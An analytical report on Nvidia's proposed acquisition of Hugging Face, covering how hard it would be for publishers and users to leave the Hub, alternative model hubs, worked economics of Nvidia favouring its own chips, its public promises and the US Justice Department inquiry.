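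Sending the files to users would be a bigger job than storing them. Pirate Face lists Qwen3.8-27B at 56 gigabytes, with 7.3 million downloads. Not every counted download fetches the weights, but if one in ten did, this model alone would have required sending about 41 petabytes. A hyperscaler could handle that easily, but a volunteer project would struggle. No model on Pirate Face's trending list had more than nine computers sharing it, and the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had only one.

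### What would stay behind

Instructions for running a model are often on its page rather than in its weights. According to *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, an article by the Italian software company noze, the GLM-5.3 page included instructions for running the model on Huawei's Ascend chips from the first day. Someone who copied only the weights would lose those instructions, which may matter more to a chipmaker with few users than the weights themselves.

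A publisher can copy its model's page to another platform, but it can't bring along users' bug discussions or the likes and download counts that help newcomers judge the model. Some publishers also require users to accept terms before downloading, and they would have to collect those agreements again on the new site.

The hardest models to move are those that other people have built from a company's original. Developers compress a popular model, or train it further for a particular language or task, and publish the result under their own names. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's report, puts the number of derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on the Hub at 151,448, growing by about 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba runs a competing hub, but it can't move these models there because they belong to thousands of other people. Its hub had just over 34,000 Qwen derivatives in March.

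### How a program finds the Hub

Existing code also keeps users on the Hub, though this tie is easier to undo. When the bank's program loads a model with Transformers, the following happens:

1. The program calls a function named `from_pretrained` and gives it the model's name, such as "Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B".
2. A smaller Hugging Face library checks whether the bank has put a web address in a setting called `HF_ENDPOINT`.
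3. If the bank has left the setting empty, as most users do, the library uses its built-in default, huggingface.co.
4. The library requests the model's files from that address and saves them on the bank's machine.

The bank's engineers can therefore redirect all these downloads by changing one setting. But the other site has to accept the same requests and offer the same models under the same names, or the program will fail. Hippius, a small hosting company, asks customers to change a different line, replacing Hugging Face's download library with its own. The company promises in *Hugging Face Alternatives* that the rest of the code will keep working.

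A one-line change is very little work for one program, but a company with hundreds of programs has to find and test them all. Many online tutorials will also still send beginners to huggingface.co. noze recommends checking after the deal that `HF_ENDPOINT` still works. Nvidia would gain little by removing it, since users could keep using an older version of the open-source library.

### The alternatives

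Developers already have several other places to get models, but each of them replaces only part of the Hub.

| Alternative | Who runs it | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | Alibaba | A full hub with models, datasets and applications | Not the usual choice outside China |
| Kaggle | Google | Models alongside datasets and data-science competitions | Owned by a company that sells cloud services and chips |
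| Cloud catalogues | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Models prepared for the company's own machines | Each leads to a single cloud |
| Ollama | An independent company | Models that run on personal computers with one short command | Less suited to training or large data centres |
| Company mirrors | The user's own employer | Approved models on the company's own servers | No outside audience |

ModelScope comes closest to a replacement for Hugging Face. Alibaba started it with the China Computer Federation (EHangzhou, *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice*, 2026). In November, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said it served more than 33 million developers (廖, *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation*, 2026). That is nearly twice the 18 million users Huang gave for Hugging Face, though the two companies may count users differently. ModelScope has also provided over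 100 million hours of free GPU time, according to the World Internet Conference, which would attract students and small companies.

ModelScope's selection is much smaller than the Hub's. 廖 puts it at more than 120,000 models, or about 4% of the Hub's total. But ModelScope reported 170,000 in March, so it may have changed how it counts them.

The number of users is also weak evidence of where developers outside China look first. 观察者网's *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the deal, says that Chinese companies almost always publish on ModelScope, but add GitHub and Hugging Face when they want a worldwide audience. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on both ModelScope and Hugging Face.

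Download figures for Qwen support this. *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026) reported about 2.045 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 and just over 3 billion from all platforms since the models first appeared. If both figures count downloads the same way, at least about two-thirds of all Qwen downloads came from Hugging Face, even though Qwen's owner, Alibaba, runs ModelScope.

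ModelScope would not give Nvidia's rivals a neutral platform either. Its owner, Alibaba, rents out cloud computing and designs its own chips, so Amazon and AMD would be moving from one competitor's site to another's. Kaggle and the cloud catalogues have the same problem. Google would not want Gemma to depend on a site that Amazon controls, and Amazon would not want to depend on Kaggle, which Google owns.

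A company mirror avoids this problem but does not replace the Hub. The bank could keep copies of the five models it uses, record the exact version of each, and check that nobody has altered the files. It could then keep using them whatever Nvidia did to the Hub. But its engineers would still go to the Hub to find their next model, and AMD would not gain any new customers from the bank's private copies.

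### What rivals have done since August

There is little sign so far of the investment Dai predicted. None of the hyperscalers or large chipmakers seems to have launched a new general hub or publicly told developers to leave Hugging Face.

Amazon, by contrast, published a new model on Hugging Face knowing that Nvidia was buying the site. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and other office work. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon offers Ergo through its own Bedrock service, but customers who want the weights download them from Hugging Face. Within days, Ergo's page there had about 1,400 likes.

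Amazon is keeping a faster version of Ergo for its own customers. This version, which it is testing on its Trainium chips, produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 for the standard version on Bedrock. Amazon uses Hugging Face to make the model known, then gives people a reason to run it on Amazon's hardware, which may be a more sensible response than building a hub.

Microsoft may have considered buying Hugging Face to gain the Hub's users. It reportedly met with the company before the deal, but the talks had ended by late August, according to AlternativeTo's *Nvidia reportedly in talks to buy open-source AI platform Hugging Face* (2026).

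The alternatives that promote themselves as independent are small. Hippius began advertising its registry as a neutral replacement when the first reports of the deal appeared, arguing mainly that it sells neither chips nor inference. Pirate Face promises copies that no company can take down, but it only accepts models already on Hugging Face and doesn't yet work with the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting. It is useful as a backup, but it would stop receiving new models if publishers left the Hub.

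Foundations have not filled the gap either. OpenMDW provides a licence but doesn't host models. The Linux Foundation also took over the Open Secure AI Alliance in September, according to *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Nvidia started the alliance, which works on AI security.

Rivals were quiet in the autumn, but that is only weak evidence of what they would do after the deal closes. Nvidia doesn't control the Hub yet, so they have had nothing to react to, and several are waiting for Nvidia to pay for their Hugging Face shares. They could also be preparing something in private.

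### Why publishers and users stay

Publishers want to be where developers look for models, and developers look where they expect to find them. Suppose 90% of developers look only on the Hub and the other 10% look only on a new site. A publisher that moves to the new site loses 90% of its potential users. This is true even if every publisher prefers the new site, because none can count on the others to move at the same time. Economists call this a network effect, and it can keep people on a platform they no longer like.

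The effect is weaker here than on a social network. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with friends who stay, but a model downloaded from a site with no other visitors works just as well as one from the Hub. A publisher can also upload the same files to both sites and reach all 100 developers with little extra effort. If enough publishers do this, users can switch without giving up any of the main models.

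But publishers can reach ModelScope's users without leaving Hugging Face, so they have no reason to withdraw. Chinese publishers have used both sites for years, and Hugging Face has remained the usual choice outside China. ModelScope also benefited because people in mainland China have had difficulty reaching Hugging Face's site since 2023. A new Western hub would not have that advantage.

A joint move would be easier than one might expect for a site with millions of users, because the Hub's downloads are concentrated among a small number of publishers. If the 50 most popular publishers still account for about 80% of downloads, as they did in 2025, a few dozen organisations could take most of the demand with them. They could even do this while staying on the Hub. If Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba released each new model on another site a week earlier, enthusiasts would soon learn to check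 that site first.

Some of the Hub's audience may be moving to other sites without any joint plan. In *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，开源社区难逃巨头收购？* (郑, 2026), Xu Yong, who runs the Chinese developer community OSChina, says that OpenRouter and similar sites have drawn attention away from Hugging Face with their model rankings. A developer can choose a model from OpenRouter's ranking and still download it from the Hub. In that case, Nvidia would own the site that distributes the models but have less influence over which ones developers choose.

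### What could make them leave

Delangue has pointed out that anyone unhappy with Hugging Face can copy its open-source software and develop it separately. SiliconANGLE called the risk of such a split a stronger check on Nvidia than any promise. That is a real check for the libraries but a weaker one for the Hub, because someone who copies the code still has to attract the users.

The companies would probably leave together only after an event that they all saw and understood in the same way. If Nvidia removed AMD's models or slowed downloads to Google's cloud, publishers would know that their competitors were also looking for another platform. Slow reviews and missing tests would be much less likely to prompt a joint move, because AMD might notice them in March and Amazon in June, and each might blame a staff shortage. The threat of leaving therefore protects rivals best against obvious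 favouritism, which Nvidia is least likely to try.

Government restrictions might also push developers to another platform. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the Hub's downloads over the past year, according to 廖, and Nvidia has warned investors that governments may restrict them. If the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove Chinese models, developers elsewhere who rely on Qwen or DeepSeek would need another source at once. Many would go to ModelScope, which already has the files.

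## Would Nvidia profit from favouring its own hardware?

Nvidia could favour its own chips on Hugging Face in many small ways, and the threat of developers leaving would discourage only the obvious ones. Whether Nvidia would use the less obvious ones depends largely on whether doing so would be profitable. It might win sales from rivals, but it could also lose users, hosting revenue and goodwill.

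Economists call it foreclosure when a company weakens its rivals by using its control of something they need. In full foreclosure, Nvidia would cut rivals off, for example by removing AMD's models from the Hub. In partial foreclosure, it would let them stay on worse terms, such as slower reviews of their code.

PYMNTS's *Incentives to Foreclose* describes three questions the European Commission asks about this risk when the merging companies are not direct competitors: whether the merged company could foreclose its rivals, whether it would have an incentive to, and whether competition would suffer. The US Justice Department is already asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to Stan. Nvidia would have some ability to do so, mainly through the free software libraries, but its incentive is harder to judge.

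Statements by executives don't settle whether Nvidia would favour its own hardware, because executives and their plans can change. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, insisted that the board had no intention of bringing Huang back. The board reinstated him six days later. Whoever runs Nvidia will face much the same costs and benefits from favouring its hardware.

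### Why Nvidia might want an open Hub

Two products are complements if people use them together, so a lower price for one increases demand for the other. For example, cheaper petrol makes people more willing to buy cars. Models, cloud services and chips are also complements, because a bank that rents a machine to run a model pays, directly or indirectly, for all three.

Suppose a customer pays $10 for a batch of answers. The model's developer gets $4, the cloud company $3 and the chipmaker $3. Customers buy 100 batches at that price. A free open-weight model then replaces the paid one, the price falls to $6, and customers buy 150 batches. Total spending drops from $1,000 to $900, but the chipmaker's revenue rises from $300 to $450. The chipmaker could charge somewhat more per batch, and customers would still pay less than before.

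Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital Management told Axios that the way for Nvidia to widen its customer base was to "commoditize other layers of the AI technology stack". In other words, he thinks Nvidia wants models and cloud services to become so interchangeable that their sellers have to compete on price.

Dai reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks open models increase demand for AI infrastructure. He told ITPro that this gave Nvidia "strong incentives" to keep Hugging Face open and working with many suppliers. If Nvidia made the Hub worse, it would damage a product that helps sell its chips.

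Hugging Face's growth plans would also be hard to achieve with Nvidia's customers alone. Delangue wants it to grow from 18 million users to 100 million "in the next few years", according to *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (Kerravala, 2026). Many of those users would own other companies' hardware, as the Hub's many Apple users already do. Kerravala considered the Hub underfunded for its importance, since storage, bandwidth and security checks are expensive. Nvidia can easily pay for these, and has a reason to if a bigger Hub increases demand for GPUs.

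### How much Nvidia depends on a few customers

Ellerbroek's argument also rests on how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from a few customers. He estimates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI provide about 70% of it. Customers that large can negotiate hard on price, but thousands of smaller businesses running open-weight models would have much less bargaining power.

Nvidia's published figures make it plausible that seven customers provide 70% of its revenue, but do not confirm it. In the quarter to October 2026, the "hyperscale" category provided $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, or 52%. Seven customers with a 70% share would have spent about $81 billion, at least $21 billion of it from outside that category. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX might account for that amount, but Nvidia does not publish their spending.

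Nvidia reports the share of revenue from its largest direct customers but doesn't name them. Three of them provided 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, or 44% in total, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). These may not be the companies that use the chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information* explains that direct customers include distributors and manufacturers that build complete systems, so one server manufacturer might be buying for several cloud companies.

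Nvidia has already become less dependent on the hyperscalers without owning Hugging Face. In Nvidia's quarterly breakdown, the hyperscale category fell from 69% of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending October 2025 to 55% in the quarter ending July 2026, then rose slightly in the autumn. Nvidia clearly wants more customers, but it is hard to tell how many the Hub would add.

### Open models do not require open hardware

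These arguments imply that Nvidia has a good reason to keep open-weight models cheap and plentiful, because they complement its chips. It has much less reason to help those models run on AMD's GPUs, which are substitutes for its own.

Nvidia could keep every model on the Hub free to download and welcome every developer, yet still let the back ends that run models on AMD chips fall behind. More people would then use open-weight models, and a larger share of them would use Nvidia hardware. This might suit Nvidia better than complete neutrality.

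Hyperscalers' cloud services can complement Nvidia's chips or compete with them. Amazon, for example, rents out both Nvidia GPUs and its own Trainium chips. Nvidia might promote Amazon's GPU machines on Hugging Face and neglect its Trainium machines.

Dai's argument therefore needs another step to show that Nvidia would be neutral about chips. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment company Founder ETFs, supplied one in an email to Axios, saying that keeping Hugging Face "compute agnostic", or treating different chips alike, would help to retain its developers. Nvidia would lose some of the benefit of having more open models if many developers left because it favoured its own chips, but it would have little commercial reason to look after AMD's customers if few developers cared about such favouritism.

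### How little Nvidia would lose if users left

By favouring its own hardware, Nvidia would put little revenue at risk on Hugging Face itself, whose entire annual revenue is $150 million. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales it keeps after direct costs, was 74.8% in its November results, so it would need about $200 million in extra chip sales to earn $150 million.

Even this comparison exaggerates the loss. Hugging Face does not yet make a profit, and losing its revenue would also save Nvidia some of Hugging Face's costs.

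Users who left Hugging Face would not necessarily stop buying Nvidia's chips. If a bank's engineers downloaded their next model from ModelScope instead, they would probably still run it on an Nvidia GPU. Nvidia would lose chip sales only if the bank used AI less, switched to a closed model running on other chips, or chose a rival's accelerator.

Nvidia is paying $12.93 billion for Hugging Face's influence over developers, and it would lose that influence if they left. Selling a few more GPUs in one quarter would not recover the purchase price. Nvidia therefore has a good reason not to drive users away, but it could still favour its own hardware in ways that most of them would tolerate.

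### What happened to GitHub

Microsoft faced a similar choice after it bought GitHub, the code-sharing site, in 2018. It promised to keep GitHub open and independent, and Patience thinks it mostly did. GitHub continued to work well with other companies' tools and did not force developers to use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

GitHub also continued to use Git, a free system that lets programmers keep complete copies of a project and its history. A dissatisfied team could therefore move its code to a competitor such as GitLab, although it would have to move its discussions and other records separately.

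Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep GitHub neutral. Its cloud service, Azure, was competing with Amazon and Google for business customers whose programmers used GitHub. If GitHub had worked badly with Amazon's cloud, those programmers might have moved to GitLab, and Microsoft would have lost contact with customers it hoped to win. Patience argues that Nvidia faces less of this pressure because it already dominates AI computing.

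The comparison is less reassuring given how GitHub has changed since Microsoft bought it. Developers have complained for years that its quality and independence were declining under Microsoft. Many of the complaints concern GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot. Critics say the work of adding it to GitHub has distracted Microsoft from the basic product. GitLab used these complaints in a 2026 marketing campaign, but it has an interest in making GitHub look bad, so the campaign is weak evidence of how serious the problems are.

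Still, the complaints suggest that Hugging Face would be more likely to favour Nvidia in how it assigns its engineers than to ban AMD. Microsoft could keep GitHub open to everyone while putting more of its engineers to work on a Microsoft product. Nvidia could similarly leave AMD's back ends in place while Hugging Face's engineers spent more of their time on software for Nvidia's GPUs. That would leave AMD worse off without breaking any promise to users.

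### When would favouritism pay?

A rough calculation can show how much Nvidia would have to gain for favouring its own hardware to be worthwhile. It is only an illustration, because several of the required figures are unpublished. All amounts are for one year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Rivals' chip sales that Hugging Face could influence | $20 billion | Assumed |
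| g | Share of those sales that Nvidia would win | To be calculated | |
| m | Nvidia's gross margin | 75% | November 2026 results, rounded |
| R | Hugging Face revenue lost | $0.15 billion | Estrada's estimate of all its revenue |
| B | Nvidia's sales that depend on open models | $50 billion | Assumed |
| d | Share of those sales that Nvidia would lose | 1% | Assumed |

Nvidia would gain the margin on the sales it won from rivals. It would lose some hosting revenue, plus the margin on its own sales that disappeared. Favouritism would therefore pay if

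g × S × m > R + d × B × m.

With the values in the table, this becomes

g × $20 billion × 0.75 > $0.15 billion + 0.01 × $50 billion × 0.75.

The right-hand side comes to $0.525 billion. Every 1% of rivals' sales that Nvidia won would bring in $0.15 billion, so Nvidia would need to win more than 3.5% of them.

That looks achievable, but the answer depends heavily on d, the share of open-model sales that Nvidia would lose:

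| Nvidia's open-model sales lost (d) | Rivals' sales it must win (g) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 51% |

Each extra percentage point of lost sales raises the share Nvidia must win by 2.5 points, because B is two and a half times as large as S. If d reached 40%, Nvidia would lose money even if it won every sale it could influence. If d were close to zero, as it might be if users left the Hub but kept buying Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia would need to win only a little over 1% of those sales.

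Nobody outside Nvidia can reliably estimate d before the deal closes. Developers' survey answers about whether they would leave if Hugging Face favoured Nvidia may be unreliable, because people often threaten to leave a service and then stay. Even an accurate count of those who left would not show how many had changed chips.

The result also depends on the assumed amounts. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not report training and inference revenue separately, and a figure for open models would require an even finer breakdown. The $50 billion used here is about 12% of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at the November rate. Patience called the open-model ecosystem a "meaningful and growing share" of Nvidia's computing revenue outside the hyperscalers. If it made up half of the $190 billion a year that Nvidia now earns from non-hyperscale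 data-centre customers, B would be $95 billion. With d still at 1%, Nvidia would then have to win 5.75% of the sales open to influence.

S may be too high. Google's use of TPUs for Gemini and Anthropic's large contracts do not depend on Hugging Face, so S should exclude those chips. If only $5 billion of rivals' sales were open to influence, Nvidia would need to win 14% of them. The $5 billion figure seems closer to the evidence on who chooses hardware through the Hub, and it makes favouritism considerably less attractive.

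By contrast, Nvidia's profit margin hardly affects the 3.5%, because a lower margin reduces the value of both the sales Nvidia wins and the sales it loses. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

### The chip shortage and the hyperscalers' response

The calculation assumes that Nvidia has chips to sell to the customers it wins. At present it does not have any to spare. If the bank switched from AMD to Nvidia tomorrow, its GPU would have to come from another customer's order, and Nvidia's total sales would stay about the same. (Extra demand might let Nvidia raise its prices, but it could probably do that already in a shortage.)

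The shortage also keeps Nvidia from losing sales, since another customer would buy any GPU the bank no longer wanted. Both sides of the formula therefore shrink, and what remains is mainly the possible loss of Hugging Face's hosting revenue. Favouritism would bring little immediate profit during the shortage, although it could create habits that help Nvidia later.

If the shortage lasts until January 2028, as Kress expects, Nvidia may own Hugging Face for six months or more before it has much to gain from favouring its own chips. If it treats rival chipmakers fairly during that time, that would be only weak evidence that it will continue to do so once the shortage ends.

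Nvidia would also have to consider how the hyperscalers might respond. The hyperscale category is now buying at a rate of about $240 billion a year. If Amazon and others reacted by moving just 1% of that spending to their own chips, Nvidia would lose $2.4 billion in sales and about $1.8 billion in gross profit. Adding this to the original calculation raises the share of rivals' sales that Nvidia must win from 3.5% to about 15.5%. (Some of the hyperscalers' purchases may already be in B, so the true figure could be a little lower.)

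Nvidia's dependence on a few large customers therefore gives it a reason not to favour its own hardware, even as it encourages the company to look for smaller buyers. The largest customers could hurt Nvidia by ordering slightly fewer GPUs than planned and using more TPUs or Trainium chips, without organising a boycott or leaving Hugging Face.

Hyperscalers would be more likely to cut their purchases of Nvidia GPUs in response to some kinds of favouritism than others. Amazon might object if Nvidia stopped supporting its Trainium chips in Hugging Face's libraries, but Google has little reason to sacrifice its own GPU supply to protect AMD. The hyperscalers are also moving work to custom chips for other reasons, so only some of Nvidia's lost sales, perhaps very few, would result from its conduct on Hugging Face.

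### Why mild favouritism could pay

Removing AMD's models from the Hub would probably be a mistake for Nvidia. Developers would notice on the first day and know Nvidia was responsible. In the original example, if Nvidia lost all of Hugging Face's revenue and 5% of its own open-model sales, the cost would be $2.025 billion a year. To break even, it would have to win more than 13.5% of the sales open to influence. It might win far fewer, because AMD's largest customers could get their models elsewhere.

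Mild favouritism would win fewer sales but carry a smaller risk. Suppose Hugging Face reviewed AMD's fixes slowly, and Nvidia won 3% of the sales open to influence as a result. Its gross profit would rise by $450 million a year. If nobody discovered the reason, Nvidia would lose almost nothing. If users did discover it and reacted as strongly as they would to an open ban, Nvidia would lose the same $2.025 billion. On these invented numbers, slow reviews would pay as long as the chance of discovery in a given year was below

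0.45 ÷ 2.025 ≈ 0.22,

or 22%. Any legal penalty would lower the chance of discovery that Nvidia could accept.

Outsiders probably wouldn't discover that Nvidia was deliberately neglecting support for rival chips, because they can rarely tell neglect from a shortage of staff. If a bank's model ran slowly on an AMD GPU, its engineers might switch to an Nvidia GPU and continue using the Hub. Nvidia would then gain a chip sale and keep the user.

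If users began to complain, Nvidia could approve the waiting fixes within a week, blame a shortage of staff and lose few users. A public ban on AMD would be much harder to explain away.

The losses might also appear only gradually. Suppose Nvidia won 5% of the sales open to influence every year, worth $750 million a year in gross profit, but lost all of Hugging Face's revenue each year. Suppose also that it lost none of its own open-model sales in the first year, 1% in the second and 5% in the third, as developers became less willing to trust the platform. Nvidia would be $825 million ahead after two years, and a manager judged on that period would consider the policy a success. After three years, it would be $450 million behind.

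None of these sums is large for Nvidia. The $450 million from slow reviews equals about half a day's gross profit at the November rate, so a chief executive would have little reason to order slow reviews and risk trouble with customers or regulators. But reviews could slow without such an order, because most Hugging Face users who rent GPUs already choose Nvidia's, and a manager with too few engineers could reasonably tell them to fix problems on those machines first.

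## What do Nvidia's promises and the competition authorities prevent?

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open. The promises mostly rule out conduct that would probably cost Nvidia money anyway, such as banning AMD's models. They barely cover slow code reviews and missing tests, which rivals have more reason to fear. Competition authorities could demand more before approving the deal. The US Justice Department has started asking questions, but by early December no authority seems to have publicly proposed any conditions.

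### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia made its promises on 3 September in the 8-K it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and in Huang's announcement on the company's blog. Inside the Suits attributes three promises to the filing and a fourth to Huang.

| Promise | Where Nvidia made it | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face stays an open platform | SEC filing and announcement | Closing the public Hub to some companies |
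| People can upload and download the models and datasets they choose | SEC filing | Removing AMD's models |
| Hugging Face keeps supporting "other silicon vendors" | SEC filing | Deleting the code for Intel's chips |
| Nvidia's hardware "will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face" | Announcement | Offering only Nvidia GPUs on Inference Endpoints |

None of the four promises is due yet, because they all concern what Nvidia does once it owns Hugging Face. Inside the Suits plans to check them when the purchase closes and again a year later. It will ask whether people can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips "on equal footing". That test is stricter than Nvidia's promise that other companies' chips would stay supported, because Hugging Face could support a chip and still let models run slowly on it.

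Cloud companies have even less to rely on. Huang wrote that developers would choose the clouds and inference providers they want, and that Hugging Face would continue to support "multi-cloud and multi-accelerator development". But none of the three promises that Inside the Suits found in the filing mentions clouds.

Some press coverage has overstated Nvidia's promises. In December EconoTimes wrote that Hugging Face would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware over competing chips, but Huang's announcement does not promise this. He promised developers a choice of hardware, which Nvidia could give them while recommending its own GPUs on every page.

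### Who could enforce the promises

A promise in an SEC filing carries more legal weight than one in a blog post, but it mainly protects investors. The SEC or Nvidia's shareholders could sue if Nvidia had misled investors with a promise it never intended to keep. They would have a much weaker case if Nvidia meant the promise in 2026 and changed its mind in 2028. Shareholders might not want to sue, since successful favouritism would raise Nvidia's profits. AMD could not easily sue, because the filing is not a contract with AMD.

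The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers. It might argue that Nvidia had deceived developers who chose Hugging Face because of these promises. That would be hard to prove because a word like "support" could describe almost any level of effort.

AMD, Intel and Qualcomm own stakes in Hugging Face, and they will lose whatever influence those stakes give them when Nvidia buys them out. Nvidia's promises will start to matter at the same time. Hugging Face's engineers would be the first to notice any neglect of rival chips, but Nvidia is setting aside up to $1 billion in shares to encourage them to stay.

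Nvidia could solve much of this problem by signing contracts with its rivals, and it has benefited from such a contract itself. When Microsoft tried to buy the games publisher Activision Blizzard, Nvidia worried that its game-streaming service would lose access to Activision's games. In 2023 Microsoft signed a ten-year contract to make them available on the service, and Nvidia dropped its objections. AMD could ask for a similar contract covering Hugging Face's libraries, with deadlines and penalties. Nvidia does not seem to have publicly offered one.

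### What the promises leave out

On the day of the announcement, Axios said it would watch whether Nvidia used Hugging Face to steer developers towards itself. None of Nvidia's four promises rules this out. The table below shows what Nvidia would have to commit to for each area where it could favour itself, and how an outsider could check.

| Area | What a binding commitment would have to specify | How an outsider could check it |
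|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | What the formula counts, with no bonus for Nvidia's models, and notice of any change | Record the trending list daily and compare models with similar likes and downloads |
| Default hardware | A recommendation that compares all types of chip on price and speed, and a deadline for adding new chips | Look up the recommended machine for the same 50 models every month |
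| Routing | The default rule, the speed measurements behind it, and a deadline for answering providers that apply to join | Time every provider on identical requests and see which one Hugging Face chooses |
| Software support | A minimum number of test machines for each rival's chips, and limits on review times | Compare the public records of tests and code reviews |
| Rivals' data | Which Nvidia employees may see other publishers' records or rivals' unreleased chips | Almost impossible without access to Nvidia's internal logs |

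Routing is probably the easiest of these to check. If Hugging Face says it picks the fastest provider, a tester with a few hundred dollars can measure the speeds and look for exceptions. But the tester could not object if Nvidia's customers got most of the traffic because their machines were the fastest.

Search ranking is harder to check without the formula. Suppose a tester found that Nemotron models ranked ten places higher, on average, than other models with the same likes and downloads. Nvidia could reply that interest in Nemotron was growing faster, and the tester couldn't tell whether the formula accounted for that. But publishing the whole formula would help people manipulate rankings with fake likes. Nvidia could instead show it to an independent auditor, who would check that it treated all publishers alike.

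The speed of software support looks easy to measure, since anyone can see when a programmer proposed a change to Transformers and when a maintainer accepted it. The difficulty is telling a deliberate delay from ordinary variation. Suppose AMD and Nvidia each submit 40 fixes a year, and review times have a standard deviation of ten days (a measure of how widely they vary around the average). Even with completely fair reviewers, the difference between the two companies' averages would have a standard error of

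10 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 2.2 days.

A gap here has to be about 4.5 days, or twice the standard error, before it is good evidence of unequal treatment. A two-week delay would therefore be obvious within a year, but a two-day delay would take about five years to detect. Even then, Nvidia could say AMD's fixes were more complicated.

Deadlines for code reviews would help only a little, because a maintainer can meet one by sending the code back with more questions. It might be better to require Nvidia to provide a set number of test machines and engineers for each rival's chips. Those are easier to count, although they would not guarantee good work.

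Promises to protect rivals' data are the hardest to enforce. Nvidia could promise to keep the Hugging Face employees who handle AMD's unreleased chips apart from its own chip designers, and to record who opens which files. AMD could not inspect those records itself. An authority could appoint a monitor to do it, but the monitor would not hear private conversations between employees.

### Huang's departure and return

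The man who had announced the promises had no job at Nvidia for 12 days in November. The board accepted his resignation as president, chief executive and director on 11 November. Some reports give the date as 12 November because the company disclosed it that day. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. Neither the new filing nor the attached press release mentioned Hugging Face, according to Inside the Suits.

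Huang's departure might deprive open-source AI of one of its greatest supporters and cast doubt on Nvidia's future commitments, according to Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026). Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it a sad day, according to the same article.

Inside the Suits pointed out that the three promises in the SEC filing were Nvidia's and still stood, whereas Huang had made the fourth on his own social-media account. This probably overstates the difference. Nvidia's corporate blog also published Huang's announcement, including the fourth promise, so a successor would struggle to dismiss it as a personal opinion. But a successor could interpret "support" less generously in all four promises.

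The directors voted on 22 November to bring Huang back, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026), and Nvidia announced it the next day. Nvidia said in its press release that the reinstatement took effect immediately, but EconoTimes reported that he resumed the role on 1 December. The difference does not affect the promises, since Nvidia did not yet own Hugging Face on any of those dates.

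Huang's position may still not be entirely secure. Nvidia said that a committee of independent directors would keep investigating reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. The board was satisfied that he had been candid and, after hearing from senior US officials, was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia is also looking for its first chief compliance officer, who might eventually have to make sure the company keeps to any conditions on the Hugging Face deal but will presumably focus on export controls at first.

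Nvidia did not withdraw any of its promises while Huang was away, and Delangue later said that the changes had not derailed the plan. But this was a mild test, because an interim chief executive with a pending deal had good reason to leave the promises in place. A successor appointed after the deal closed, under pressure to increase chip sales, would be a much better test.

### What the Justice Department is asking

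On 28 October, Reuters reported that the Justice Department had asked about control of AI distribution and possible harm to Nvidia's rivals, citing two people familiar with the matter. Officials have also asked what would happen to Hugging Face's competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions. Bloomberg also covered the inquiry that day, in an article La República published in Spanish as *El Departamento de Justicia investiga el acuerdo de Nvidia con Hugging Face* (2026).

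These questions are close to the concerns that analysts raised in August. Asking them shows that officials take the concerns seriously enough to investigate, but not that they agree. It is also fairly routine for officials to ask questions about such a large purchase by the world's most valuable company.

The inquiry runs alongside a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. The broader investigation covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it has pressured customers. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (2026), officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce GPUs if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

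That allegation concerns different products, but if Nvidia did use its GPUs to sell other things, officials would have reason to doubt that it would treat Hugging Face as a separate, neutral business. Nvidia could, for instance, offer GPUs sooner to cloud companies that accepted less favourable terms on Inference Providers. None of the four promises covers such a deal, which would be made in private sales meetings and leave no trace on the Hub.

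The department declined to discuss the inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", which is the White House's term for AI, according to Stan. The statement is little help in predicting the outcome, because officials could advance AI either by letting Nvidia invest in open models or by protecting its competitors. Wallstreetcn found no sign that Trump was personally involved.

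### How the US review could end

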